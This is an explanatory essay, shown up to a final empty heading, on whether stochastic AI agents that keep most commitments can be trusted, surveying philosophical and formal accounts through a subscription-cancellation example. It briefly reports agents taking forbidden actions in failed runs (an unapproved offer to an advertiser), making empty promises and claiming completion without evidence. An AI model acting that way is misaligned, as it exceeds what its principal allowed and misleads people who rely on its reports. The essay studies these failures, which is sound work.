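# Can an AI agent that keeps its commitments only some of the time be trusted?

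## Trust, commitments and randomness

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by taking its own actions, such as writing messages, filling in forms and spending money. The person or organisation that relies on it is its principal. Many agents are stochastic, meaning that two runs (complete attempts at a task) can differ even when they start from the same input. Such an agent can make the same promise twice and keep it only once. Philosophers, computer scientists and statisticians have written about whether trust in such an agent can ever be justified, and they disagree.

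An agent has promised its owner 100 times to cancel a subscription before it renewed, and has kept 97 of those promises. The other three times, the subscription renewed and the merchant charged the owner's card. When the agent makes such a promise again, the owner might conclude that it will very likely cancel, or that it is "97% trustworthy", if that phrase means anything. The owner might also conclude that an agent that has broken its word three times has not earned trust at all.

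Variation of this sort is large even in the best current agents. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday work inside an organisation, the strongest agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time (with so few tasks, that last figure could be off by nearly ten points either way). It passed some runs and failed others on 32 tasks, and on half of these it did something the task had ruled out during a failed run, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a wider gap for an older agent running on GPT-5, which solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% on all ten. An agent that fails a task breaks a promise only if it made one, but an agent this inconsistent will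 break some of the promises it makes about such tasks. The harm can extend beyond the agent's owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulty in forming credible commitments and trust among the things that can keep people and AI agents from arrangements that would benefit both.

### What a commitment consists of

Computer scientists had a precise notion of commitment well before language models. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, treats it as a relation with four places: a debtor, who is committed; a creditor, who receives the commitment; a condition that the debtor must bring about; and a context, the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a version with six parts that suits AI agents better, because it includes time:

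$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

Here x is the debtor (the agent, in the example) and y is the creditor (the owner). If condition φ holds (the subscription is still running), the debtor must do α (cancel it) within time δ (the days left before renewal). A release, ρ, would end the obligation early.

Singh insists that a commitment be judged by what happens in the world, not by what anyone believes or intends. A commitment to make the sky green differs from a commitment to make it look green to the creditor. An agent that promised to cancel a subscription has not kept its commitment if it only tried hard or led its owner to believe the subscription was gone.

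Who may let the agent off? Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, give a strict answer: the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, or anyone the operator's policy authorises. Rank has nothing to do with it. If an office assistant has promised Alice to book a room, Alice's manager cannot cancel the promise just by being her manager, while a junior colleague whom Alice left in charge can. (Models often get this wrong, in both directions.)

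A promise can end in several ways, and they belong in different columns of the owner's record.

| Outcome | In the subscription case | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Honoured | The agent cancels before the renewal date | One of the 97 |
| Broken | The agent had the means to cancel, the promise still bound it, and the date passed | One of the 3 |
| Released | The owner decides to keep the subscription and tells the agent so | Outside the 100 |
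| Lapsed | The agent promised to cancel once the owner confirmed, and the owner never confirmed | Outside the 100 |
| Empty | The agent had no means of cancelling when it made the promise | Outside the 100, in a list of its own |

A commitment can expire without being broken. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a system for expressing commitments over exchanges of messages, a merchant quotes a price and must ship the goods if the customer pays within ten units of time. The merchant then has five more units of time to ship. If the customer never pays, the commitment expires and nobody has failed. The merchant violates it only by not shipping in time after the customer has paid.

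An empty promise is one that the agent's configuration makes impossible to keep. The standard example in Tang and colleagues' work is a chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" although it will not run again until the user writes. A promise can also be empty because no tool performs the action, or because a third party would have to act and the agent has no way to enlist one. An empty promise shows that the agent offers more than its software can do, but it is not evidence about how the agent treats promises it can keep. An owner who only wants to avoid the charge may not care about this difference, but it matters to anyone predicting whether the agent will keep promise 101, since adding a single missing tool could let the agent keep a whole class of promises that used to be empty. If an agent has a scheduler and promises a cancellation but never makes the scheduling call, its promise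 was not empty, and the agent has broken it once the date passes.

Singh distinguishes release, which the creditor or the group grants, from cancellation, in which the debtor revokes its own commitment. An agent that writes on the last day to say it will not manage after all has cancelled, and unless an agreed rule permits that, the owner has good reason to count the commitment as broken. Reports of completion also need checking. Under the scheme in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's report that it has finished does not discharge a commitment until the party that delegated the task has verified the evidence. Insufficient evidence does not prove a violation either. The figure of 97 is therefore meaningful only if the owner checked the card statements and did not just count messages saying "done".

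### Trust and reliance

In an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley imagines a partner who comes to rely on her to make dinner every night and plans his evenings around it. But she has never committed to cooking, and he knows she would not want it to become a matter of trust between them. If she does not make dinner one evening, he may be hungry and disappointed, but he has no grounds for feeling betrayed, which he would have if she had promised to cook.

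Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will happen, whatever the reasons behind it. An owner who notices that an agent tends to cancel unused subscriptions without being asked can rely on that habit. Trust is an attitude of depending on the agent to honour its commitments, and philosophers disagree about what else it includes. On Hawley's minimal account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, from whatever motive. Annette Baier held that one must also count on the other's goodwill. Risk-assessment views, as the philosopher Karen Jones calls them, equate trusting with judging the risk of reliance to be low, which leaves no real difference between trust and reliance. A theorist's view of trust largely determines whether the three failures are forecasting errors or wrongs that the agent, or the people behind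 it, did to the owner.

An agent's trustworthiness is whatever about it makes trusting it justified, whether or not anyone does trust it. *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems* (Chien and Danks, 2025), the philosophical paper closest to this question, also treats trustworthiness as relative to a person. The same agent, if it might make a stray monthly charge, can be trustworthy for an owner who wouldn't mind the charge but not for one whose account the charge would overdraw.

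### Three things called random

The 97 successes and 3 failures could have come about in quite different ways.

The agent may be stochastic in the strict sense, meaning that it randomises. A language model typically produces its output by drawing from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the same renewal notice may lead it to schedule the cancellation on one run and only file the notice on another.

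An agent can also behave the same way every time and still break some commitments because the world is uncertain. For example, it might always submit the form on the last afternoon and fail three times in a hundred because the merchant's website is down.

The failures may also seem random only because the owner lacks a fact. Chien and Danks describe a sandwich-making robot that stops working at high temperatures, a limit its user doesn't know about. The robot follows a fixed rule, but its failures seem random to the user. Similarly, a subscription agent might always succeed with merchants that accept cancellations online and always fail with those that require a telephone call. If three of the hundred required a call, the agent's three failures would seem random to an owner who didn't know the rule.

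Chien and Danks define "stochastic" in two ways. They first apply it to any system that contains a probabilistic process, detectable or not, and later to variation that either matters to the user's values or lies beyond the user's knowledge. On the later definition, the robot counts as stochastic, but an agent that only words its confirmation differently each month does not. The change makes sense for a theory of trust, but it makes randomness depend partly on the observer. Other writers go further. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the result of a toss better than by guessing, even though a coin toss is the textbook case of chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes more generally that the border between chance and ignorance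 reflects an analyst's decision about where to stop refining.

That may be right, but the owner still has good reason to ask which case applies, because the remedies differ. If the agent randomises independently each time, a second attempt before the deadline cuts the failure rate from 3 in 100 to about 9 in 10,000. If the trouble is unreliable websites, starting a week earlier will help more. If the trouble is merchants that can only be reached by telephone, repeated attempts won't help, but an owner who learns which merchants these are can predict every future outcome exactly and make those three calls personally.

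### What the 97% is a probability of

Probability has several interpretations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains in detail. In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess (2026) complains that many authors never specify which one they mean.

A frequency is the proportion of events in a set that turned out a certain way, such as 97 promises kept out of 100. It is easy to establish but hard to apply to promise 101, which will be either kept or broken. It also depends on which events are counted. If the agent kept all 80 of its promises about streaming services and 17 of 20 about gyms, its frequency is 97% for subscriptions overall but 85% for gyms, and the owner has to decide which figure to use for a gym membership.

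A degree of belief measures someone's confidence. On the classic analysis, it is the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar. An owner who believes to degree 0.97 that the agent will cancel therefore regards 97 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. Two owners with different information can reasonably hold different degrees of belief.

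A propensity is a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome, such as a die's tendency to land on three. Charles Peirce thought the tendency belonged to the die itself, while Karl Popper thought it belonged to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. Popper's version seems to fit AI agents better, because the same model will keep a different share of its promises if it has a different scheduler or deals with different merchants.

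The keeping rate, written p, is the probability that an agent honours a commitment of a given kind in given circumstances. p is most naturally read as a propensity, with the 97 successes as evidence about it and the owner's degree of belief as an estimate of it. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches p. The kind of commitment and the circumstances matter, as the figures for the GPT-5 agent show. The agent succeeded ten times out of ten on 36% of tasks and failed all ten times on roughly 22%. If its success rate were the same for every task, the first figure would require a rate of about 90%, and an agent with that rate would almost never fail the same task ten times running. Its rate must therefore have varied a great deal from one task to another, and an average over all of them would be a poor guide to any one.

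### "It will" and "it will, with probability p"

If trust is deterministic, the owner expects the agent to cancel without exception. People ordinarily hold each other to this kind of expectation, and Chien and Danks observe that most professional roles carry it. A patient, for example, expects the doctor to give the best treatment, even if doctors may differ over what that is. If trust is stochastic, the owner expects the agent to cancel with probability p and plans for the 1 − p chance that it won't.

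One broken promise refutes the deterministic expectation that an agent always keeps its promises, but it is only weak evidence against the stochastic expectation that the agent keeps 97% of them. A string of broken promises would be stronger evidence. The two expectations differ more as the number of promises grows. If the agent keeps each promise independently with probability 0.97, it has about a 74% chance of keeping all of the next ten and less than a 50% chance of keeping all of the next 23. Slipping from the stochastic expectation into the deterministic one can also be dangerous. Chien and Danks give the example of a car that drives safely 99% of the time, with no sign of when it will not. Its owner may come to treat "nearly always" as "always" and stop watching the road.

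An owner who was told "I will cancel it" and then paid for another year has a complaint. It is less clear whether an owner who knew all along that p was 0.97 can blame the agent for one of the expected 3% of failures. Burgess treats a promise as a declaration of intention that may prove inaccurate, not as a guarantee or an obligation, so a single miss would give this owner little to complain about. The complaint would be stronger under Singh's account, in which commitments constrain the debtor (here, the agent) and revoking one is subject to rules.

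Four views compete over what the owner may conclude.

- Trust requires commitments to be kept every time, so three broken promises in a hundred show an agent that the owner can use but should not trust.
- Trust is an estimate of how often an agent keeps its promises, and the owner should trust this one to the degree that the record supports, somewhere near 97%.
- Trust depends on the agent's values, so the owner needs to know what lay behind the three failures, and randomness that leaves those values intact does no harm.
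- A commitment should state its own probability, in which case the fault lay in the wording: the agent should have promised to cancel in time with a probability of at least, say, 95%, and the owner should judge it against that.

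## The view that trust requires commitments to be kept every time

An agent that writes "I will cancel it" about a subscription has made an unqualified promise to cancel it. On the strictest of the four views, trusting the agent means expecting with certainty that it will keep that promise.

Ordinary promises give the view some support. The philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *evidence agency and bad faith* imagines someone saying "I promise to try to be faithful to you" to the person they love. The promise sounds hollow, even though being faithful may be hard, some people fail at it, and nobody can do more than try. A promise to be faithful 97% of the time would presumably sound at least as hollow.

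Chien and Danks give much of the reasoning for this view as it applies to AI systems, although they do not hold it and instead propose a test based on the agent's values. By their definition, people who trust make themselves vulnerable because they justifiably expect the other party to act in support of their values. This often means giving up a fallback. For example, an owner who trusts the agent doesn't also put the renewal date in a calendar, so they have no protection the one time the agent fails.

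### How randomness weakens the usual grounds for trust

People usually come to trust a system by watching it work, knowing its role, or hearing about other people's experience with it. Chien and Danks argue that randomness weakens all three grounds for trust.

The running example is an image generator asked for a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich. If it produces something unusual once in every 10,000 outputs, a user who looks at 1,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. An auditor who collects far more outputs could do better, for instance by using Bayesian inference to estimate which values best explain the system's behaviour. But the findings might not carry over to other settings, since a model that handles pictures of sandwiches well may handle pictures of people badly.

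A program with no randomness can also hide a rare fault that appears only on an input nobody has tried. Randomness makes this worse because the agent may fail even on a case where it has already succeeded. A deterministic agent that has cancelled a membership at a certain gym will do so again as long as nothing relevant has changed, whereas a stochastic agent that has done it ten times could still fail the eleventh time.

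A role can support trust before there is any track record. Patients can reasonably trust a new doctor on the first visit because doctors must be certified and meet professional standards. Many AI systems have no such role, and a stochastic system fits existing roles badly because it might, for example, recommend different treatments for the same patient depending on when someone asks. Chien and Danks also worry about a loop in which the public trusts a system because regulators approved it, while regulators keep approving it because the public seems content. Inconsistent results make it harder for either group to notice a problem.

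The argument from roles does not show that trust requires commitments to be kept every time. A professional role defines what a doctor owes each patient, so any failure to meet that obligation is a lapse. But doctors who occasionally lapse still hold their roles, and their patients still trust them.

Other people's experience is also less useful when an agent is stochastic. Suppose a friend's agent cancelled a gym membership without trouble, and the owner has the same agent and the same gym. A deterministic agent would get the owner the same result, but a stochastic one might not, because the friend's success is only one sample of what it does. Reports from thousands of users would provide good evidence of how often the agent keeps its commitments, but on the strict view even a high rate is not enough for trust.

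### The cost of staying alert

Chien and Danks's most practical argument is that occasional, unpredictable errors force users to stay vigilant all the time. They imagine a system that helps with medical diagnosis and is usually right but occasionally, through randomness, suggests a diagnosis at odds with best practice. A doctor who knows this cannot tell which suggestions are bad and so has to check all of them, even though much of the point of trusting the system was to avoid that work.

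Much of the work of checking the subscription agent comes from not knowing where it will fail. If its three failures all involved telephone-only merchants, an owner who knows this needs to check only three cancellations. If the failures are random, the owner must check all 100 to catch the same three, which is more than thirty times as much checking for the same failure rate.

An agent that must be checked every time can still save work if checking is much quicker than doing the task. Looking for a charge on a card statement takes a minute, while cancelling a subscription by hand can take much longer. Checking a diagnosis properly may take nearly as long as making one, so the agent may save little work there. The owner could also decide that a small charge isn't worth checking for, but a defender of the strict view would call that an affordable gamble rather than trust.

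People may also respond badly when failures are rare. Some become complacent, like the car owner who stops watching the road, but Chien and Danks expect others to withdraw their trust entirely after a failure. A failure can cast doubt on earlier results too. An agent's owner who finds an unexpected charge may start to wonder about all the cancellations that nobody checked.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

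In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that constant checking is incompatible with trust, because to trust something to do a job is to have stopped questioning whether it will. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, since there is nowhere else to step, but tests it before each step and does not trust it. The same person trusts a pavement and walks along it thinking about something else.

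Nguyen gives this attitude two levels. A person who trusts an agent to cancel is disposed to accept immediately that it will, and to deflect questions about that acceptance. They therefore need stronger reasons to reopen the question than they would ordinarily need to doubt that the agent will cancel. People need attitudes like this because they cannot think about everything at once. A novice climber keeps worrying about the rope, even after reading that modern ropes do not break in standard circumstances. In one training method, the climber jumps off the wall repeatedly until falling becomes boring. The climber learns little new about ropes from the later jumps, but stops thinking about the rope and can focus on the climb.

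An account like this suits AI agents because it doesn't require them to have goodwill or any other state of mind. Nguyen thinks people can trust ropes, calendars and search engines in this way, though he also recognizes forms of trust that only people and groups can receive. When such objects fail, people can feel something close to betrayal, because they had made the objects part of their own thinking and acting. An owner who has handed all renewals to an agent, and no longer keeps track of the dates, has made the agent part of their thinking in a similar way.

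An unquestioning attitude can survive some failures, so an agent may not have to be perfect to deserve one. A person who trusts a friend about films can find that the friend got one cast list wrong and still accept everything else the friend says about cinema. Nguyen also describes a memory researcher who knows that human memory is fallible, including her own, but never questions her particular memories of breakfast or a doctor's appointment. An owner could likewise know that the agent keeps 97% of its promises and still not question any particular promise.

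An owner who trusts an agent in this way risks what Nguyen calls gullibility, which is letting things into one's own thinking and acting too readily. This kind of trust makes people efficient by removing checks, but that lets errors spread. It also exposes people to changes they cannot see. A search engine's workings may change without its users knowing, and so may the model behind a subscription agent. Nguyen's account therefore supports part of the strict view, because an agent whose failures force its owner to keep asking whether it will keep its commitment this time has not earned this kind of trust. But Nguyen does not require that the agent never fail.

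### Verifying the present case

An owner could also check, before each promise falls due, that the agent will keep it, instead of relying on past behaviour. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, build a formal account of "actual trust" on this idea. Their example is an autonomous delivery vehicle. It may have completed every earlier delivery but be unable to make the next one because its battery is low. Even if it is fully charged and close by, it may be busy with someone else's parcel.

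On their account, one agent i trusts another agent j (or a group of agents) with a task t only if i can verify that j is able and committed to deliver t. They reach this in steps. Abstract trust requires only that j have some action or sequence of actions available that would ensure the result. Epistemic trust adds that i must know about j's abilities. Commitment trust adds that j must be committed to doing the task for i. In simplified notation, the full condition is

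$$\text{able}(j,t)\ \wedge\ \text{knows}(i,j)\ \wedge\ \text{committed}(j,t,i)$$

"Commitment" here means one that is publicly announced. It stands in for the agent's intentions, because full access to those would breach privacy and good software design. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah express the conditions in Event-B. In this method, a designer starts with an abstract mathematical model and adds detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model is a valid refinement of the previous one.

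For promise 101, the owner would confirm that the agent has a working scheduler, that this merchant accepts online cancellations and that the agent has taken on the job. This ability check is useful because it would expose empty promises, like those Tang and colleagues describe, before the owner relied on them.

Yet the scheme doesn't fit stochastic agents well, because it treats ability and commitment as either true or false. An agent can be fully able to cancel, announce that it will, and then sample a continuation in which it only files the renewal notice. If "ensure" means that nothing can go wrong, the owner can never trust such an agent. If it means only that the agent has a suitable action available, the owner will trust it even on runs when it fails. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah leave degrees of trust to future work. Their proofs can show that the model never records trust when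 a condition is missing, but not that the vehicle will arrive.

### Commitments as strategies

In *A Question of Trust*, Müller (2006) judges an agent by the strategy it follows. Müller uses a theory of branching time, in which the past is a single line and the future is a tree. A history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, the agent's options divide the histories still possible into groups, and choosing an option means choosing a group. An agent can rarely choose one exact history, because nature and other agents also affect what happens.

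A strategy s, as Müller, in *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action*, defines it, gives advice for each moment m. The advice, s(m), is the group of histories to choose there. The histories that the agent can reach from m by following the advice are the ones the strategy admits:

$$\text{Adm}(s,m)=\{h \text{ through } m : h\in s(m')\ \text{for every moment } m' \text{ on } h \text{ after } m\}$$

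A good strategy for cancelling may still fail if the merchant's website crashes, but it should rule out any case in which the website works and the agent never submits the form.

Commitments vary in stringency, and Müller orders an agent's possible strategies by stringency too. An agent lives up to a commitment, and is trustworthy with respect to it, if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires. In the subscription case, submitting the form on the last afternoon would be a lax strategy. Submitting it a week early would be more stringent, and also checking for a confirmation and trying again if none arrives would be more stringent still. A promise about a cheap magazine might require only submitting the form a week early, but if the charge would overdraw the owner's account, the promise might also require checking and trying again.

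Müller (2008) argues in *Living up to one's commitments* that living up to a commitment matters more for trust than fulfilling it. Two examples from the earlier paper on continuous action help explain why. In one, John was crossing the street when a bus hit him. In the other, God was creating a unicorn when he changed his mind. Neither finished, but John did everything anyone could expect of him, whereas finishing the unicorn was entirely up to God. An agent that tries to submit the form in good time but can't because the website has crashed is like John, while one that drops the form halfway to start another task is like God.

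The line between these cases can depend on how strict the standards are. Müller says that what counts as crossing the street by lax standards may count as running into it by stricter ones. If websites often crash on the last afternoon before a renewal is due, an agent that always waits until then to renew can hardly blame the crash when it misses the deadline.

Müller's measure of overall trustworthiness is an average of such single-case assessments, so it can differ from the agent's record. An agent that follows a sufficiently stringent strategy for all 100 of its promises but fails to keep three because of freak outages is still fully trustworthy. Another agent might submit every form at the last minute and have a perfect record only because it got lucky each time. This is compatible with Singh's insistence on judging commitments by what happens in the world, because the first agent's three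 promises can count as unfulfilled without counting against its trustworthiness.

### Why certainty is too much to ask

If trust literally required certainty that an agent will keep every commitment, no person or program could be trusted. Even a deterministic program can fail, because it depends on electricity, networks and other people's servers. People fall ill, forget things and, as Müller observes, abandon tasks through weakness of will. Yet trust doesn't require certainty in other cases, since experienced climbers trust ropes that could conceivably break.

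The demand that commitments be kept every time also fits badly with the purpose of trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trusting someone leaves the truster open to betrayal. Chien and Danks define trust partly in terms of vulnerability and treat it as a matter of degree. An owner who could be certain of the result would not be vulnerable and so would not need to trust the agent.

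Removing an agent's power to go back on its word could make its commitments more reliable. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment in roughly these terms, as binding oneself so that reneging becomes impossible or costly. For instance, a system could lock in a cancellation request as soon as the agent makes the promise. This would stop the agent from reneging, but the merchant's website could still crash. Hammond and colleagues also warn that AI systems able to bind themselves could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could prevent recourse when the stakes are high.

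### The weaker version

A more defensible version of the strict view requires that the agent never choose to fail. While a promise binds it, the agent follows a strategy as stringent as the promise requires, and there is no chance that it will choose to abandon that strategy. It may still fail because of outside events. It can also meet this standard while having the power to abandon the strategy, since on Müller's account an agent's later choices are real choices even when its strategy has already set a default for them.

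The requirement to keep every commitment is too easy to meet, because an agent could promise almost nothing. The chapter *Trustworthiness*, which develops the commitment account of trust associated with Hawley, describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments by being cautious about making new ones and diligent in keeping old ones. Someone who avoids commitments as far as possible can therefore be trustworthy. But jobs and friendships often commit people to taking on further commitments, and an assistant that answered every request with "I'll see what I can do" would fail at its job.

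Plenty of randomness is compatible with the weaker version. The agent may vary its wording, the order in which it handles merchants, or its choice between two equally good ways of cancelling. If its policy π gives the probability of each action a at each moment m, the requirement is that

$$\pi(a\mid m)=0$$

for every action a that departs from a sufficiently stringent strategy while the agent could still follow one. An agent that cancels on 97% of runs and merely files the notice on the other 3%, with nothing outside it having gone wrong, fails this test. It would still fail if the 3% were one in 10,000. Taken at face value, the test excludes most agents built on language models, since a model that samples from its full distribution gives at least a tiny probability to almost any continuation.

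An unlucky draw seems more like a change of mind than like John's bus, because the draw is part of how the agent selects its actions and nothing outside the agent intervened. Similarly, a person who rolled a die each month to decide whether to keep a promise would be hard to excuse for breaking it. The agent's defenders could still argue that the draw is more like the bus, and Müller's definitions don't settle this, because a strategy in that framework recommends options without assigning probabilities to them.

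Even so, the weaker version can rank agents in a way that few owners would accept. Suppose one agent abandons one promise in 10,000, at random, and keeps the rest. Another never abandons a promise and takes every precaution its promises require, but unavoidable outages prevent it from keeping three in a hundred. Only the second agent meets the weaker version's standard, although an owner who wants to avoid unwanted charges would do far better with the first.

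## The view that trust is an estimate of how often promises are kept

On the second view, trusting an agent just means estimating how likely it is to keep its promises, and a higher estimate means more trust. An owner who prefers whichever agent delivers more often, whatever the reasons for its failures, already takes this view.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gives the best-known statement of the view in *Can we trust trust* (1988). He defines trust as a level of subjective probability, which is how likely one person thinks it is that another will do a certain thing. The estimate counts as trust only if the person makes it before they can monitor the action, or without any prospect of monitoring it, and only if the action affects what they will do. An owner who has already seen the merchant's confirmation no longer needs to trust the agent.

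Economists use the word in much the same way. Furlong describes their version as purely calculative, meaning that people attach probabilities to what others will do, and these probabilities capture every belief that matters to the decision. Some writers treat trust as a threshold instead of the probability itself. Allegra Lab's *trust a pragmatics of social life*, for instance, describes a threshold on a distribution of expectations about other people's behaviour. On this view, an owner with an estimate of 0.97 trusts the agent only if that estimate meets the threshold.

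### Trust as an expectation about a promise

Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, apply the idea to promises in particular. If S has promised something to R, then R's trust in S is R's expectation that S will keep the promise. "Expectation" has its mathematical sense here. Score the promise 1 if S keeps it and 0 if S doesn't. If R thinks S will keep it with probability q, R's expectation is

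$$E_R = 1\cdot q + 0\cdot(1-q) = q$$

Trust is therefore a number between 0 and 1, and R has a separate number for each kind of promise. A keeping rate of 1 is just the top of the scale, and the increase from 0.99 to 1 is no bigger than the increase from 0.98 to 0.99.

Bergstra and Burgess consider a policy of writing an agent off after a single failure, which they call "damnation". They think it is excessive because something outside the agent's control may have stopped it from keeping its promise. But they can't rule it out, because their definition lets the truster choose the policy behind every estimate and doesn't require the estimate to be calibrated. A truster can give a new agent a starting estimate of 1, ½ or 0, depending on temperament. On this account, someone who holds the strict view just has a harsh policy.

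It also matters whose promise the owner has in mind. Bergstra and Burgess point out that "I trust my computer to give the right answer" could be about the computer or the company that wrote its software. An owner could likewise trust the agent to cancel, or trust its developer to supply an agent that will. The 97 kept promises are direct evidence about the agent, but the developer's dealings with other customers may be better evidence about the developer.

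The chances of keeping separate promises can be combined. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of cancelling its owner's old broadband and a 90% chance of ordering the new one. The chance that it does both is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%. If two agents, one with a 97% chance of success and the other with 90%, each try to cancel the same subscription, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.03 × 0.10, or 99.7%. Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. If one outage tends to cause both failures, the first figure is too low and the second too high.

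Owners might also pool their estimates. Bergstra and Burgess regard a reputation as little more than a rumour, because whoever receives it usually can't tell what evidence lies behind it. Still, they propose a way to combine everyone's ratings, in which each member of a network votes on the others and votes from members with higher standing count for more:

$$\lambda W_A=\sum_B T_{BA}W_B$$

Here T_BA is B's trust in A, W_A is A's standing, and λ is a scaling constant. In the paper's example, eight agents rate each other on paying bills. Five of them only receive payments, so nobody has rated them. Their standing is therefore 0, and their ratings of the others have no effect. A perfectly reliable agent that hasn't yet made a promise would also score 0, so the score measures reputation rather than trustworthiness.

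### What an agent can promise

Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004, after building CFEngine, a program for managing data centres. CFEngine used autonomous agents to keep machines in line with a policy, while other approaches relied on remote commands or formal logics of obligation. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) states the theory's basic rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

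"Agent" here covers people, programs, cells and even door handles (a door handle counts as promising to open a door). Each promise to give something needs a matching promise to accept it, and only the overlap has any effect. If the subscription agent offers to cancel any subscription its owner no longer uses, but the owner gives it access to only one card, the overlap is the unused subscriptions on that card.

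The agent can promise to submit the cancellation form in time, but strictly speaking it can't promise that the subscription will end, because the merchant has to end it. Promises that depend on someone else are conditional, like "if the book arrives, I will read it by Monday". Burgess counts such a promise as complete only if the agent also promises to obtain what it depends on. When a delivery passes through a chain of intermediaries, the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. Burgess observes that people often choose to trust because tracking everything would be too much work.

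The wording of a promise therefore affects the keeping rate. If the three failures were all website crashes, an agent that had promised only to submit the form would have kept all 100 of its promises, but the owner would still have paid the same three charges.

Burgess holds that promises are not guarantees, so whoever relies on them must plan for failure. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle. Under this principle, if the agent fails to cancel and the owner pays for another year, the owner has only their own policy to blame, since they could have put the date in a calendar or set up a second agent. This is reasonable advice for someone who knows how often the agent keeps its promises, but it seems harsh on an owner who was told only "I will cancel it" and could not know how much backup to arrange.

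### Whether every agent looks random from outside

Burgess also argues that even agents that follow fixed rules must look random to each other, because each can observe the others only at a limited rate. If this is right, no one can do more than estimate how an agent will behave.

The argument relies on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. If a signal contains no frequency higher than B, samples less than 1/(2B) apart are enough to reconstruct it completely. For example, a signal that goes through at most one cycle a day needs more than two samples a day. Burgess infers that to assess a promise perfectly, the receiver must sample twice as often as the sender may send. Two agents might manage this. But in a network of equally capable agents, each would have to sample twice as fast as all the others, which is impossible, so agents will sometimes miss or misread what others do. Burgess concludes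 that a system of agents can never be deterministic.

The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Sampling too slowly makes a signal ambiguous, but it needn't make it look random. For example, an agent might promise to keep a streaming plan paused but, because of a bug, pause it one day and resume it the next. An owner who checks every other day will find the plan always paused or never paused, depending on which day they start, and will estimate the keeping rate as 1 or 0 when the plan is really paused half the time. Only an owner who checks on irregular days will see something like a series of coin tosses, because their own schedule is irregular.

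Agents can monitor each other even if none is faster than the others. The theorem compares how often one party looks with how quickly the other's signal changes, and an agent can look often while changing slowly. For example, if two agents each change what they are doing at most once an hour and check on each other every 20 minutes, neither will miss a change.

Many promises also leave a lasting record. The owner can tell whether the subscription renewed by checking the card statement once after the renewal date, even if they rarely looked before then. Messages can also wait in a queue. Burgess compares promises to TCP, an internet protocol in which the sender resends whatever the receiver hasn't acknowledged, so a slow receiver can still get everything.

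An owner can seldom be certain that an agent's p is exactly 1, even when it is, because people with limited time miss things and their mistakes get into their estimates. If an agent cancels every subscription but the owner overlooks two confirmations in a hundred and counts those cancellations as failures, the owner's record will show 98% although p is 1.

### How often to check

An owner with an estimate of 0.97 still has to decide how closely to watch the agent. Burgess treats this decision as one of two components of trust. The other is assessed trustworthiness, which is the owner's summary of past experience rather than a property of the agent. The owner uses it to decide whether to deal with the agent at all. Burgess sometimes calls the rate at which the owner checks on the agent "kinetic trust" and sometimes "kinetic mistrust", while *γ(3,4) 'Attention' in Cognitive Agents* (2025) calls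 it attentiveness. *A Promise Theory Perspective on the Role of Intent in Group Dynamics* (2024) counts everything from idle curiosity to intense scrutiny as kinetic mistrust.

The two components are linked because checking takes work. *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes* (Burgess and Dunbar, 2024) relates trust in something to the work saved by not verifying it. Most people never check whether their electricity is being supplied as promised, which leaves them free to do other things.

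To get a formula, let V_S be the receiver's assessment of how well the sender will keep its promise, and V_R the receiver's assessment of its own side of the exchange, which serves as a yardstick. The difference between them is a trust deficit. The receiver covers part of it by checking at rate v and accepts the rest as risk:

$$V_R-V_S=\tfrac12\rho v^2+\text{risk}$$

Solving for the checking rate gives

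$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2\,(V_R-V_S-\text{risk})}{\rho}}$$

The larger the constant ρ is, the less the receiver checks for a given deficit. If the accepted risk is as large as the deficit, the receiver doesn't check at all.

Burgess does not specify the units. For illustration, we can set V_R to 1 and ρ to 2, and treat v as the share of promises the owner checks.

| Estimated keeping rate | Deficit | Checks per 100 promises, accepting no risk | Checks per 100 promises, accepting a risk of 0.01 |
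|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 39 | 37 |

The deficit in the last row is 15 times the deficit in the first, but an owner who accepts no risk checks only about four times as often. Burgess considers this a relatively low-effort way to deal with doubt. Machines might check much more than people do, because they can check each other so fast that the effort they could put into surveillance has no obvious upper limit. Burgess expects a battery-powered vehicle to plan its checking differently from a service in a data centre.

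### What is definition and what is testable

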